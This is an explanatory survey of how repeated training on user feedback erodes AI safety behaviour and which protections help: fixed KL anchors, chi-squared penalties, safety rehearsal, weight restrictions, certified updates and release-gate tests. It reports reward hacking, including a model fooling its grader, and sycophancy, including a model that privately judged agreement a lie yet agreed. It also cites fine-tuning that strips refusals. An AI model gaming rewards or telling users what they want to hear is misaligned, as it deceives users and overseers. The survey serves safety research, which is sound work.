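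Suppose the reward slightly favours a behaviour that starts at a probability of 2%, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.5 relative to the previous version. With a fixed anchor, the same reward and β multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, relative to the first version.

| After update | Share, moving anchor | KL from previous version (nats) | KL from first version (nats) | Share, fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
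| 1 | 3% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 3% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.009 | 0.15 | 3% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.021 | 1.43 | 3% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.001 | 3.78 | 3% |

With the moving anchor, no single update moves the model more than about 0.021 nats, yet after ten updates the model is 1.43 nats from where it began. Summing the ten step distances doesn't reveal this drift either, because they total only 0.11 nats.

When a model is trained with a penalty of weight β against a fixed reference, adding a penalty against the previous version doesn't change where the model ends up, whatever weight the added penalty has. With an unchanged reward, repeated updates still settle at the fixed reference's odds multiplied by exp(reward advantage/β). The added penalty controls only how quickly the model gets there. Slowing the model down gives the developer more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit how far the model eventually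 moves.

The fixed anchor also limits good changes. Suppose the reward favours a good habit, such as running a project's tests before declaring a task finished, by the same amount as the unwanted behaviour, and the habit also starts at 2%. The fixed anchor stops it at 3%. The developer would have to divide β by ten for the habit to reach 54%, and the unwanted behaviour would then reach 54% as well.

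A reasonable compromise is to keep one trusted checkpoint as the anchor through many updates and replace it only with a checkpoint that has passed full testing. An unwanted behaviour can then compound only when the developer replaces the anchor, which happens 12 times a year if the replacements are monthly and about 1,750 times if they are every five hours. The tests before each replacement should include a comparison with the original checkpoint, since a comparison with the last anchor would miss a slow drift across replacements.

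Moving the anchor can also improve training within a single run. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that Reference Resets, an existing technique that updates the reference during training, gave better results on a summarisation task and led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate. This is a good reason to use resets in a run that ends in a full evaluation, but it is weak evidence about how they would work in a loop that runs for months on a reward whose flaws stay the same.

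### Does anchoring stop over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation means pushing a learned reward so high that the thing it was supposed to measure gets worse. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained language models to raise the smaller models' scores. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score after RL followed

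R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the score that the model is training on keeps rising. Language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preference pairs directly, without a reward model, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving that step out.

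A limit on distance should help if the developer sets it near the point where the true score peaks. But when Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths, the model reached a higher learned reward at a given distance without a measurable improvement in the true score. The penalty only made training settle sooner, so its effect was much like stopping early. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty can control how far training moves the model but doesn't make the model better at a given distance.

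In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which also used a large reward model as the true objective, training with no anchor lowered the starting model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a run that stops in time also avoids the collapse. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight, β, by looking at the true score. A developer who trains on users' reactions has no true score, and has to set β with a trusted substitute or guess.

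Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the limit. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no more real improvement, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats. They tested the dependence on M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The square-root-of-log curve explained about 95–99% of the variation, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

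A huge volume of user data doesn't justify moving a production model very far from the trusted checkpoint. Even this rule is probably too permissive, because Aouad and colleagues assume that labels are correct or randomly noisy. More data averages out random noise, but not a taste for flattery that many users share. Aouad and colleagues also optimised by picking or reweighting responses from a fixed model, without training a new one. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so a KL budget derived from one method can't simply be transferred to the other.

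### Rare and extreme errors

A KL penalty works only if large gains in reward require large moves away from the reference, and Kwa and colleagues show that this condition can fail. They write the measured reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. Errors are light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

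Suppose the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a response from the reference having an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. If the model is changed to give such a response once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 1 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead gives a response with an error above a million once in every million responses, the average reward still rises by about 1, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. Ever rarer and more extreme errors can therefore raise the average reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and the true value of the responses barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a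 good one when it becomes a target.

Seeking rare, large errors is no longer an efficient way to gain reward when the errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining 1 in average reward by seeking errors above 1,000 takes about one nat of divergence from the checkpoint, and seeking larger errors doesn't reduce that. Even the most efficient way to gain 1 takes about 0.3 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value itself has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal model's true value grow without bound. Independence is a strong condition, and they acknowledge that it probably doesn't hold in practice. For example, when an answer flatters a user for holding a false belief, the flattery both makes the answer bad and causes it to be overrated.

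To see which case applies to real reward models, they scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open-source reward models. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and one result was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that would earn extreme scores. A model that used the best one they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from its reference and would gain less than 0.03 in reward. So those two reward models didn't seem to have the loophole, although light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

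Rewards built from production data could be different. A thumbs-up has a fixed value, but the number of messages in a conversation or lines of code kept has no natural ceiling. Kwa and colleagues show that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, so the cap on the user signal that protects the older rewards also prevents this problem, provided that the rest of the reward is bounded too. They think a hard KL limit wouldn't prevent it. A model with a fixed KL budget could make its hacks rarer and more extreme, or let the quality of its ordinary answers slip, and still score higher.

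Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. For a single reply, this is the average, over the trained model's responses, of π/π_ref − 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows slowly as a response becomes much more likely than under the reference, whereas chi-squared grows in proportion to the ratio. In the earlier case of a 5% response type that becomes certain, KL is 3 and chi-squared is 19. If the response type started at one in a million, KL is 14 and chi-squared is nearly a million. In the heavy-tailed example, a gain of 1 from errors above 1,000 requires a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, and more extreme errors require even more, so the trick no longer works.

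Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. The bound rises with the gain in measured reward and falls with a term proportional to √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), where ρ is the correlation between the measured and the true reward on the reference's own behaviour. If the gain is bigger than that term, the true reward must have risen. A KL penalty on actions gives no such guarantee in general. The practical advantage was slight in their chatbot experiment, where the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL. That gap is smaller than the spread between KL runs with different random seeds, though the chi-squared runs varied less. The theorem also needs ρ, which is difficult to estimate when the only evidence about the true reward is what users did next.

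### What anchoring costs in learning

Suppose the trusted checkpoint solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Raising its success rate to 100% requires a KL divergence from the checkpoint of at least ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, on those prompts. If the divergence is limited to 0.5 nats, the success rate can reach at most about 66%.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) proves a related result about the reasoning that models write before they answer. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for getting the final answer to a maths problem right. Models trained this way sometimes drift into reasoning that people can't follow, which makes it harder to check what they are doing. Sullivan and Koller measure the drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that any limit on the drift also limits the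 reward a model can attain, because some looser limit always allows a higher reward.

The proof relies on an extreme case. The model with the highest reward gives only the most likely answer to each question, while human language gives every possible answer some probability, so the divergence between them is infinite. Divergence from a checkpoint, in the direction that anchors usually measure it, stays finite even when the model becomes certain of an answer, so a limit above that amount doesn't reduce reward at all. With a lower limit, the same trade-off between divergence and reward applies. Sullivan and Koller don't establish how steep it is in practice, and they note that some tasks may need very little drift. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers made its reasoning more readable by penalising mixed languages, but lost some performance.

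Some developers have decided that a KL penalty isn't worth its drawbacks. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind two recent open models, GLM-4.5 and OLMo, dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answer than when the reward comes from users' reactions. Ackermann and colleagues replace it with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from weights where a small change would alter the reward sharply. They argue that reward hacks tend to occur at such sharp peaks in the reward. In one run, a small model learning grade-school maths learned to fool the language model that marked its answers, and its real accuracy collapsed as the gradient grew. Gradient regularisation prevented this, and it outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments.

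Gradient regularisation probably wouldn't protect a production training loop against flattery. Ackermann and colleagues don't show that it keeps a model away from wide regions where the reward is consistently wrong. Agreeable answers probably form such a region, since users will like them in many different phrasings. Gradient regularisation also doesn't limit how far a model moves from a trusted checkpoint, so it can't replace a fixed anchor against slow drift.

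It may be better to anchor only the behaviour that should stay the same. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) moves the constraint from the language model's tokens to the reward model's internal representation of the responses, which leaves the language model freer to change its wording. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, instead use a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona, the character a model takes on under a given system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In their coding experiment, ordinary RL produced reward hacking 42–55% of the time, depending on the system prompt. The persona penalty cut this to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried and kept the accuracy gains.

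That result comes from one preprint, in a setting where the researchers could run hidden tests to tell a hack from a real solution. They also fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how far the behaviour spread to other prompts. It generally spread furthest when the training prompt was close to the model's default persona. Production data from a general-purpose assistant come largely from that default setting, so whatever the model learns from users there is likely to appear under other prompts too.

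### An anchored model in use

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble et al., 2026) describes a commercial model trained with an anchor. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, built the model in August by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters. The company trained it on synthetic records of agents using tools, with no customer content and no RL, so the work tests anchoring in a single update, not in a production loop.

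The training loss had two parts. One rewarded the model for reproducing the training responses, with more weight on tokens to which it already gave higher probability. The other, with a weight of 0.1, penalised distance from a frozen copy of GLM-5.2. For each token of a training response, the code computed ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is now the probability that GLM-5.2 gives the token divided by the probability that the new model gives it. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Writer also tried a weight of 0.02 but paired it with a higher learning rate, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the anchor's effect.

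Du and colleagues say that the anchor preserves the base model's general capabilities. They also say that it can reasonably be expected to limit drift in refusals, but that they hadn't verified this "with rigorous experimentation". They later describe a partial test on FORTRESS, a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Without Writer's system message, Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 for safety on the adversarial prompts, and GLM-5.2 scored 58.4. On the harmless prompts, they scored 97.4 and 97.2 respectively. With the system message that Writer adds automatically, Palmyra x6's safety score rose to 67.0.

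Du and colleagues call the scores without the system message nearly identical. That is fair for one update, but the result was three points worse, and a similar loss at every update of a production loop would add up to a serious decline. They give no score for a version trained without the anchor. The training was also gentle in other ways, with a single pass over a small dataset at a very low learning rate, so the anchor may not be what kept the loss small.

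The anchor also applied only to the training responses, all of which were records of tool use. The loss did not directly keep the model's answers to dangerous requests from changing, so any protection there had to carry over from very different prompts.

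## What else keeps safety behaviour intact through repeated updates?

Palmyra x6 lost three points of safety in one gentle, anchored update on harmless data, and less careful training on such data can do far more damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They sent the models 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made safety worse. Some categories, including malware and fraud, suffered more than others, so a single overall refusal rate can understate the damage in those categories.

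Newer open models are no more robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the training was harsh, with five passes at a high learning rate. Llama also lost about 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so any sensible release gate would have blocked it.

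A gentler run in the same study is more worrying. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen only from 68.6 to 65.3, but its rate of harmful answers had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%. A developer therefore can't infer from good capability scores that a model still refuses harmful requests, or from one model's results that another will stay safe. Guo and colleagues didn't test frontier models.

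### Why refusals are easy to lose

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but that training disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still rose, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. They also transplanted the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal signal. This result adds little evidence, because only a normalisation and a read-out step follow the final layer, so a transplant there would carry over almost any difference between two models.

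The better evidence is that refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers down to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had received extra safety training beforehand. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

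*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature for why further training can weaken safety behaviour. Safety training may shape little more than the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small fraction of the weights. A model may also revert towards its pre-trained behaviour, since pre-training involved far more data. These explanations are largely compatible, and all suggest that safety training changes a model only superficially.

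Training on harmless data doesn't always weaken safety behaviour. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The share of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that a safety classifier flagged fell from 59% to 50% on one benchmark and from 83% to 72% on another. Results for a 4-billion-parameter model were mostly similar, with one slight rise. About 1% of the training questions touched on safety, and the team didn't test training without them.

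The training method may have helped as much as the questions. Qi's and Guo's teams trained models to imitate answers they hadn't written, which changes many of a model's habits at once. Wang's team trained each model on its own responses, with a better-informed copy of the model as the guide. RL on production data also starts from the model's own responses, so it may erode refusals more slowly than the imitation experiments suggest. But users seldom reward a refusal, so training would still push the model to refuse less.

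### Mixing safety data into every update

The most direct protection is to keep training on the safety behaviour. The developer collects harmful requests with good refusals, along with harmless requests that look alarming but should be answered, and includes some of each in every update. In RL, the developer supplies the same prompts and scores the replies against written rules instead of users' reactions. The safety examples then counteract the decline in refusals caused by the rest of the data.

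Rehearsal, or mixing safety examples into the training data, helped Qi and colleagues only partly. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The best mixture undid about 12 of the 26 points of damage, and doubling its safety examples brought no further gain. Guo's team repaired their models completely with far fewer examples, but they applied them after the harmless training, when no other data competed with them. This suggests ending each update with a short pass of safety data alone. Neither team repeated the cycle, so it isn't known whether so few examples would still be enough after fifty rounds.

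Rehearsal mainly protects the behaviours it covers. Wang's team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 plainly unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. Flagged answers fell from 59% to 38% on one benchmark but stayed at 83% on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. The model also refused more harmless prompts (7.6%, compared with 4.8%). In Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard safety data did little to stop models encouraging harmful habits. The safety data therefore has to cover the failures that user feedback produces, such as agreeing with a false belief, as well as requests for weapons or malware.

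### Leaving out the damaging examples

Screening training data for harmful content won't find every example that weakens refusals. Qi's team wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to describe itself as an obedient agent. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the examples, but after training on them, the model gave answers graded as most harmful to 87.3% of harmful requests.

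Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, look at an example's effect on the weights instead of its content. An example's gradient is the change in weights that would make the model fit it better, and the size of the gradient shows how hard the example pulls. For each batch of training data, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the model's loss on each example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean.
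2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each model learned four tasks in turn: general instructions, grade-school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. With the method, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to an average of 10.2% of 520 harmful requests across the four stages, compared with 36.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its average task score was slightly higher, at 60.9 compared with 59.1. Training took 51% longer because the method computes a separate gradient for each candidate example.

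The abstract's claim that the method preserves safety has to be matched to the right experiment. The method retained 83–88% of safety in a single fine-tuning run on general instructions, not in the four-task sequence, while choosing the same number of examples at random retained 73–78%. These percentages measure how well refusals survive small random changes to the weights.

The examples with the largest gradients weren't obviously dangerous. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for the middle group, and many came from classification or short factual questions. Their gradients were large because the model would have written something longer. This makes the method an awkward fit for production data. In RL, the size of an example's gradient depends on its reward as well as on how unexpected the response was, so a filter on gradient size would tend to discard surprising responses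 with strong feedback. Those are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn from.

Guo's team also found limits to selection. They used two published rankings to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should do the least damage. One ranking compares the direction of each example's gradient with that of harmful examples, and the other uses gradient size, adjusted for answer length. With either ranking, the trained models still gave harmful answers more than 52% of the time. Guo's team trained far more aggressively than Bach's, which may explain why selection protected their models so much less.

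### Restricting which weights may change

A developer can instead leave the data alone and limit where the update may go. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty

λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its earlier value, λ sets the overall strength, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's behaviour on earlier data depends on that weight. Weights with a high F become expensive to move. EWC protects refusals only if the developer computes F on data that include them. O-LoRA gives each new task its own small set of directions in weight space, at right angles to the directions that earlier tasks used.

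Bach and colleagues compared both methods with theirs on the four-task sequence:

| Method | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% | – |
| Random subset of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% | not reported |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 42% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | not reported |
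| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 51% |

O-LoRA looks like a good tradeoff, although it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's task performance by about three points. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because Llama's rates varied enormously from stage to stage. Swapping the maths and medical tasks lowered Llama's rate with the KL penalty from 43.6% to 11.0%. Task order therefore mattered more than most of the protections did, and operators can't choose the order in which production requests arrive.

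O-LoRA would also run out of unused directions. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B have a width of 4,096, and the team used 32 directions per task. If every update used 32 directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, none would be left after 128 updates, or under four weeks at one update every five hours. A developer would have to reuse directions after that, and the protection would start to weaken.

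### Certified updates

None of these restrictions comes with a guarantee. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, December 2025) describes how to calculate a region of weight space in which a model provably keeps a chosen level of performance on an earlier task. The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

To check a box, the method passes its limits through the network layer by layer to calculate the worst output that any weights inside the box could produce. An optimiser enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the worst case acceptable. The developer can then train on any data with any algorithm, as long as the training code moves the weights back into the box whenever they leave it. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights must stay inside the overlap of all their boxes. Each new task can only shrink the overlap,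 and if it disappears, training has to stop unless the developer has kept some old data to calculate new boxes.

The certificate requires a random sample of the earlier task's data and a measure with fixed upper and lower limits, such as accuracy. It also needs a safety margin because the sample is finite. For a measure between 0 and 1, N test cases and a permitted failure probability of b, the margin is √(ln(1/b) / 2N). With 1,000 harmful requests and b = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying that a model answers at most 5% of such requests would require the worst case in the box to be about 1.1% on the sample. The certificate would cover only requests like those in the sample, so it might not cover a new kind of jailbreak.

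Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small image network on handwritten digits and the final classifier of a larger image model. For text, they certified a single layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the fixed outputs of a language model. They haven't certified a chat model's refusals. On two digit tasks, their method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training, but the main obstacle to scaling up is that the worst-case estimates become looser as networks get deeper. The limits on the early layers then become so tight that those layers can hardly change. A more realistic near-term use might be the small classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs, which also need regular updates.

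### Steering during training

Training-time steering targets a particular trait, such as flattery, by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The developer records activations while the model writes flattering replies and while it writes plain ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with flattery, which can also be used for monitoring. The developer adds some of this direction to the activations during training and stops doing so before release.

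Adding the direction for an unwanted trait during training reduces how much of that trait the model learns from the data. Suppose the model would flatter a user 20% of the time and the training data contain a flattering reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards flattery is proportional to one minus the model's current probability of flattering, or 0.8. If steering raises that probability to 90% during training, the push falls to 0.1. Subtracting the direction would instead make the model learn extra flattery to fit the data, and the extra would appear once the subtraction stopped.

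This logic may not carry over to rewards from production data. Suppose users received unsteered replies, of which 20% were flattering and earned 1 and the rest earned 0. If the training code subtracts the average reward of 0.2, the flattering replies score 0.8 and the plain ones −0.2. If steering raises the probability of flattery to 90% during the update, the flattering replies push the model towards flattery by only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. But the negative score on plain replies also pushes the model towards flattery, and steering strengthens that push to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. The total is 0.16, the same as without steering. The developer could also steer the model while it serves users, so that the data matched the model in training, but customers would then receive the flattery.

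### Tests so far

The experiments in this section that measured refusals or certified updates did not train on real users' reactions. Qi, Guo and Wang's teams each studied a single round of harmless training, which Wang's team followed with safety training in some runs. Bach's team trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks in sequence, and the certified updates covered up to five stages on small image classifiers. A production loop that updates every five hours makes five updates in about a day. Cursor has trained on real users' reactions at that pace, but its published A/B test didn't measure refusals.

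Williams and colleagues' simulated loop came closer to production, and safety data had only a weak effect in it, which is evidence against relying on safety data alone. A developer with logged production data could run a more informative test, without exposing users to the resulting models, by applying fifty past updates in sequence, with and without each protection, and measuring refusals after each update. The logged user reactions would become less reliable as the test model diverged from the one users had reacted to, but the test would show whether small losses accumulate.

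## How should a release gate be built?

Protections inside training can fail, so the developer still has to test each checkpoint before users receive it. A release gate is made of blocking tests, which a checkpoint must pass to be released. For each test, the developer sets the prompts, the reference model, the largest acceptable loss, and the response to a failure before seeing any results. If the checkpoint fails, the old version should stay in service. Tracked tests also produce scores, but those scores don't stop a release.

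A developer can run many good tests and still have a weak gate if few of the results can block a release. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to follow overall progress than to stop a launch. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Blocking on impressions can work for a company that ships an update every ten weeks, but a company that produces four checkpoints a day can only block releases with thresholds set in advance.

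### What the suite should cover

| Behaviour | Prompts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud, some of them disguised | The model helps |
| Answering harmless requests | Innocent questions that resemble harmful ones | The model refuses |
| Resisting sycophancy | Pushback, stated opinions, bad plans | The model agrees without good reason |
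| Honesty | Questions with a false premise, tasks that can't succeed | The model accepts the premise or claims success |
| Supporting users in distress | Long conversations with signs of crisis or delusion | The model misses the crisis or feeds the delusion |
| General ability | Coding, maths, knowledge, following instructions | The score falls by more than the tolerance |

Each behaviour needs its own threshold, because in an average, a gain in coding could offset a drop in refusals of harmful requests. Some behaviours also need a second test for the opposite failure. For example, a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests, so the gate also needs to test it on harmless ones.

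A sycophancy test also needs a counterpart that catches stubbornness. *Pressure, What Pressure?*, a 2026 paper on reward design, splits resistance to sycophancy into two conditions: the model's answer shouldn't change when the user merely applies pressure, and it should change when the evidence does. A stubborn model meets only the first. To check both, the researchers write two contexts for each question, with evidence pointing in opposite directions.

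No single public test is enough to evaluate how a model responds to users in distress. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) points out that empathy tests don't measure whether the model tells the truth, while safety tests focus on crisis detection or guardrail performance.

### Measuring sycophancy

The most common test checks whether a model drops a correct answer under pushback. In SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, the model answers a question and then receives four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites a source. Only a change from right to wrong counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues ran it with 500 maths and 500 medical questions. The final versions of their three small open models had failure rates of 43%, 46% and 68%.

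The type of pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. Appeals to authority swayed the models more than social pressure did in a single message, but social pressure swayed them more under repeated pressure. A gate that tests only one kind of rebuttal could therefore miss an update that makes the model vulnerable to another.

A second type of test measures agreement with a stated opinion. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. If users' views were evenly split, a model that ignored them would agree about half the time. Yang and colleagues' three final models agreed 92–94% of the time. Scores that high are a bad sign for the models, and they also make the test a poor gate, since an update that made the models more inclined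 to agree with users could hardly raise them.

Tests of social sycophancy evaluate the advice that models give. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether each reply, for example, validates the user's feelings or avoids direct guidance. A later version includes 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts that tell one conflict from both sides. A model that clears both narrators of blame is agreeing with whichever one is speaking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that leading models endorsed an average of 47% of a set of problematic actions.

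The right target differs between these tests. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) sets the target endorsement rate at zero for problematic actions and at the human advisers' rate for ordinary requests for advice. It also counts how often a model blames someone whom the Reddit community had cleared. A gate could use the same count to block an update that reduced flattery by making the model harsh.

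Short tests miss failures that take time to develop. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who is sure of a false belief and argues for it over as many as 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. In one conversation, the user believes that traffic lights detect waiting cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically and still held firm at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. In reasoning the user couldn't see, it identified agreement as a lie and planned a correction that it left out of its reply.

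The table shows the share of conversations in which each model had endorsed the false belief or, in a second set of questions, a stereotype:

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
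| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

On the stereotype questions, a five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score. The false-belief figures include a few cases (2–8%) in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own scores should be read with some caution, though its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

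Testing with an adaptive user is expensive, so Tang and colleagues ran only 100 conversations per set. That is enough to compare models but too few for a gate, because with 100 conversations per version and a failure rate near 50%, a developer could reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more. Fixed scripts cost less but apply less pressure. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate by turn 5 was 20% with fixed scripts and 50% with the adaptive user.

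Tests for delusion have the same problem. Spiral-Bench, which *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes, simulates 20-turn conversations with a suggestible user on themes including conspiracies and AI consciousness. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of the same length with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the API and some through the chat product. In the chat product, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, though both still behaved badly to a substantial degree.

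A gate should test the product as users experience it, including features such as memory of past conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

*DelusionEval* (2026) takes real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, gives the model under test the conversation up to a certain point, and classifies its next reply. This needs only one reply per history, so a developer could run it on every checkpoint. But it can't show whether a conversation with the new model would have reached that point, and 18 people are a narrow sample.

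### Which version to compare with

If a gate lets each release score up to one point below its predecessor, twenty releases can lose a total of twenty points without any of them failing. On a five-hour cycle, that takes just over four days. Comparing every release with the same trusted checkpoint limits the total loss to one point, apart from errors in the test.

Medical regulators use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, with a tolerance of five points. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Each one looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but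 every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When each update was compared with the last approved version, the software ended up clearly worse than the original on both measures.

A fixed baseline can become too easy to beat. In another of their simulations, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The policy that compared only with the first version did worst, because after the early gains the software was so much better than the original that the policy approved nearly everything, including the declines. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in that simulation.

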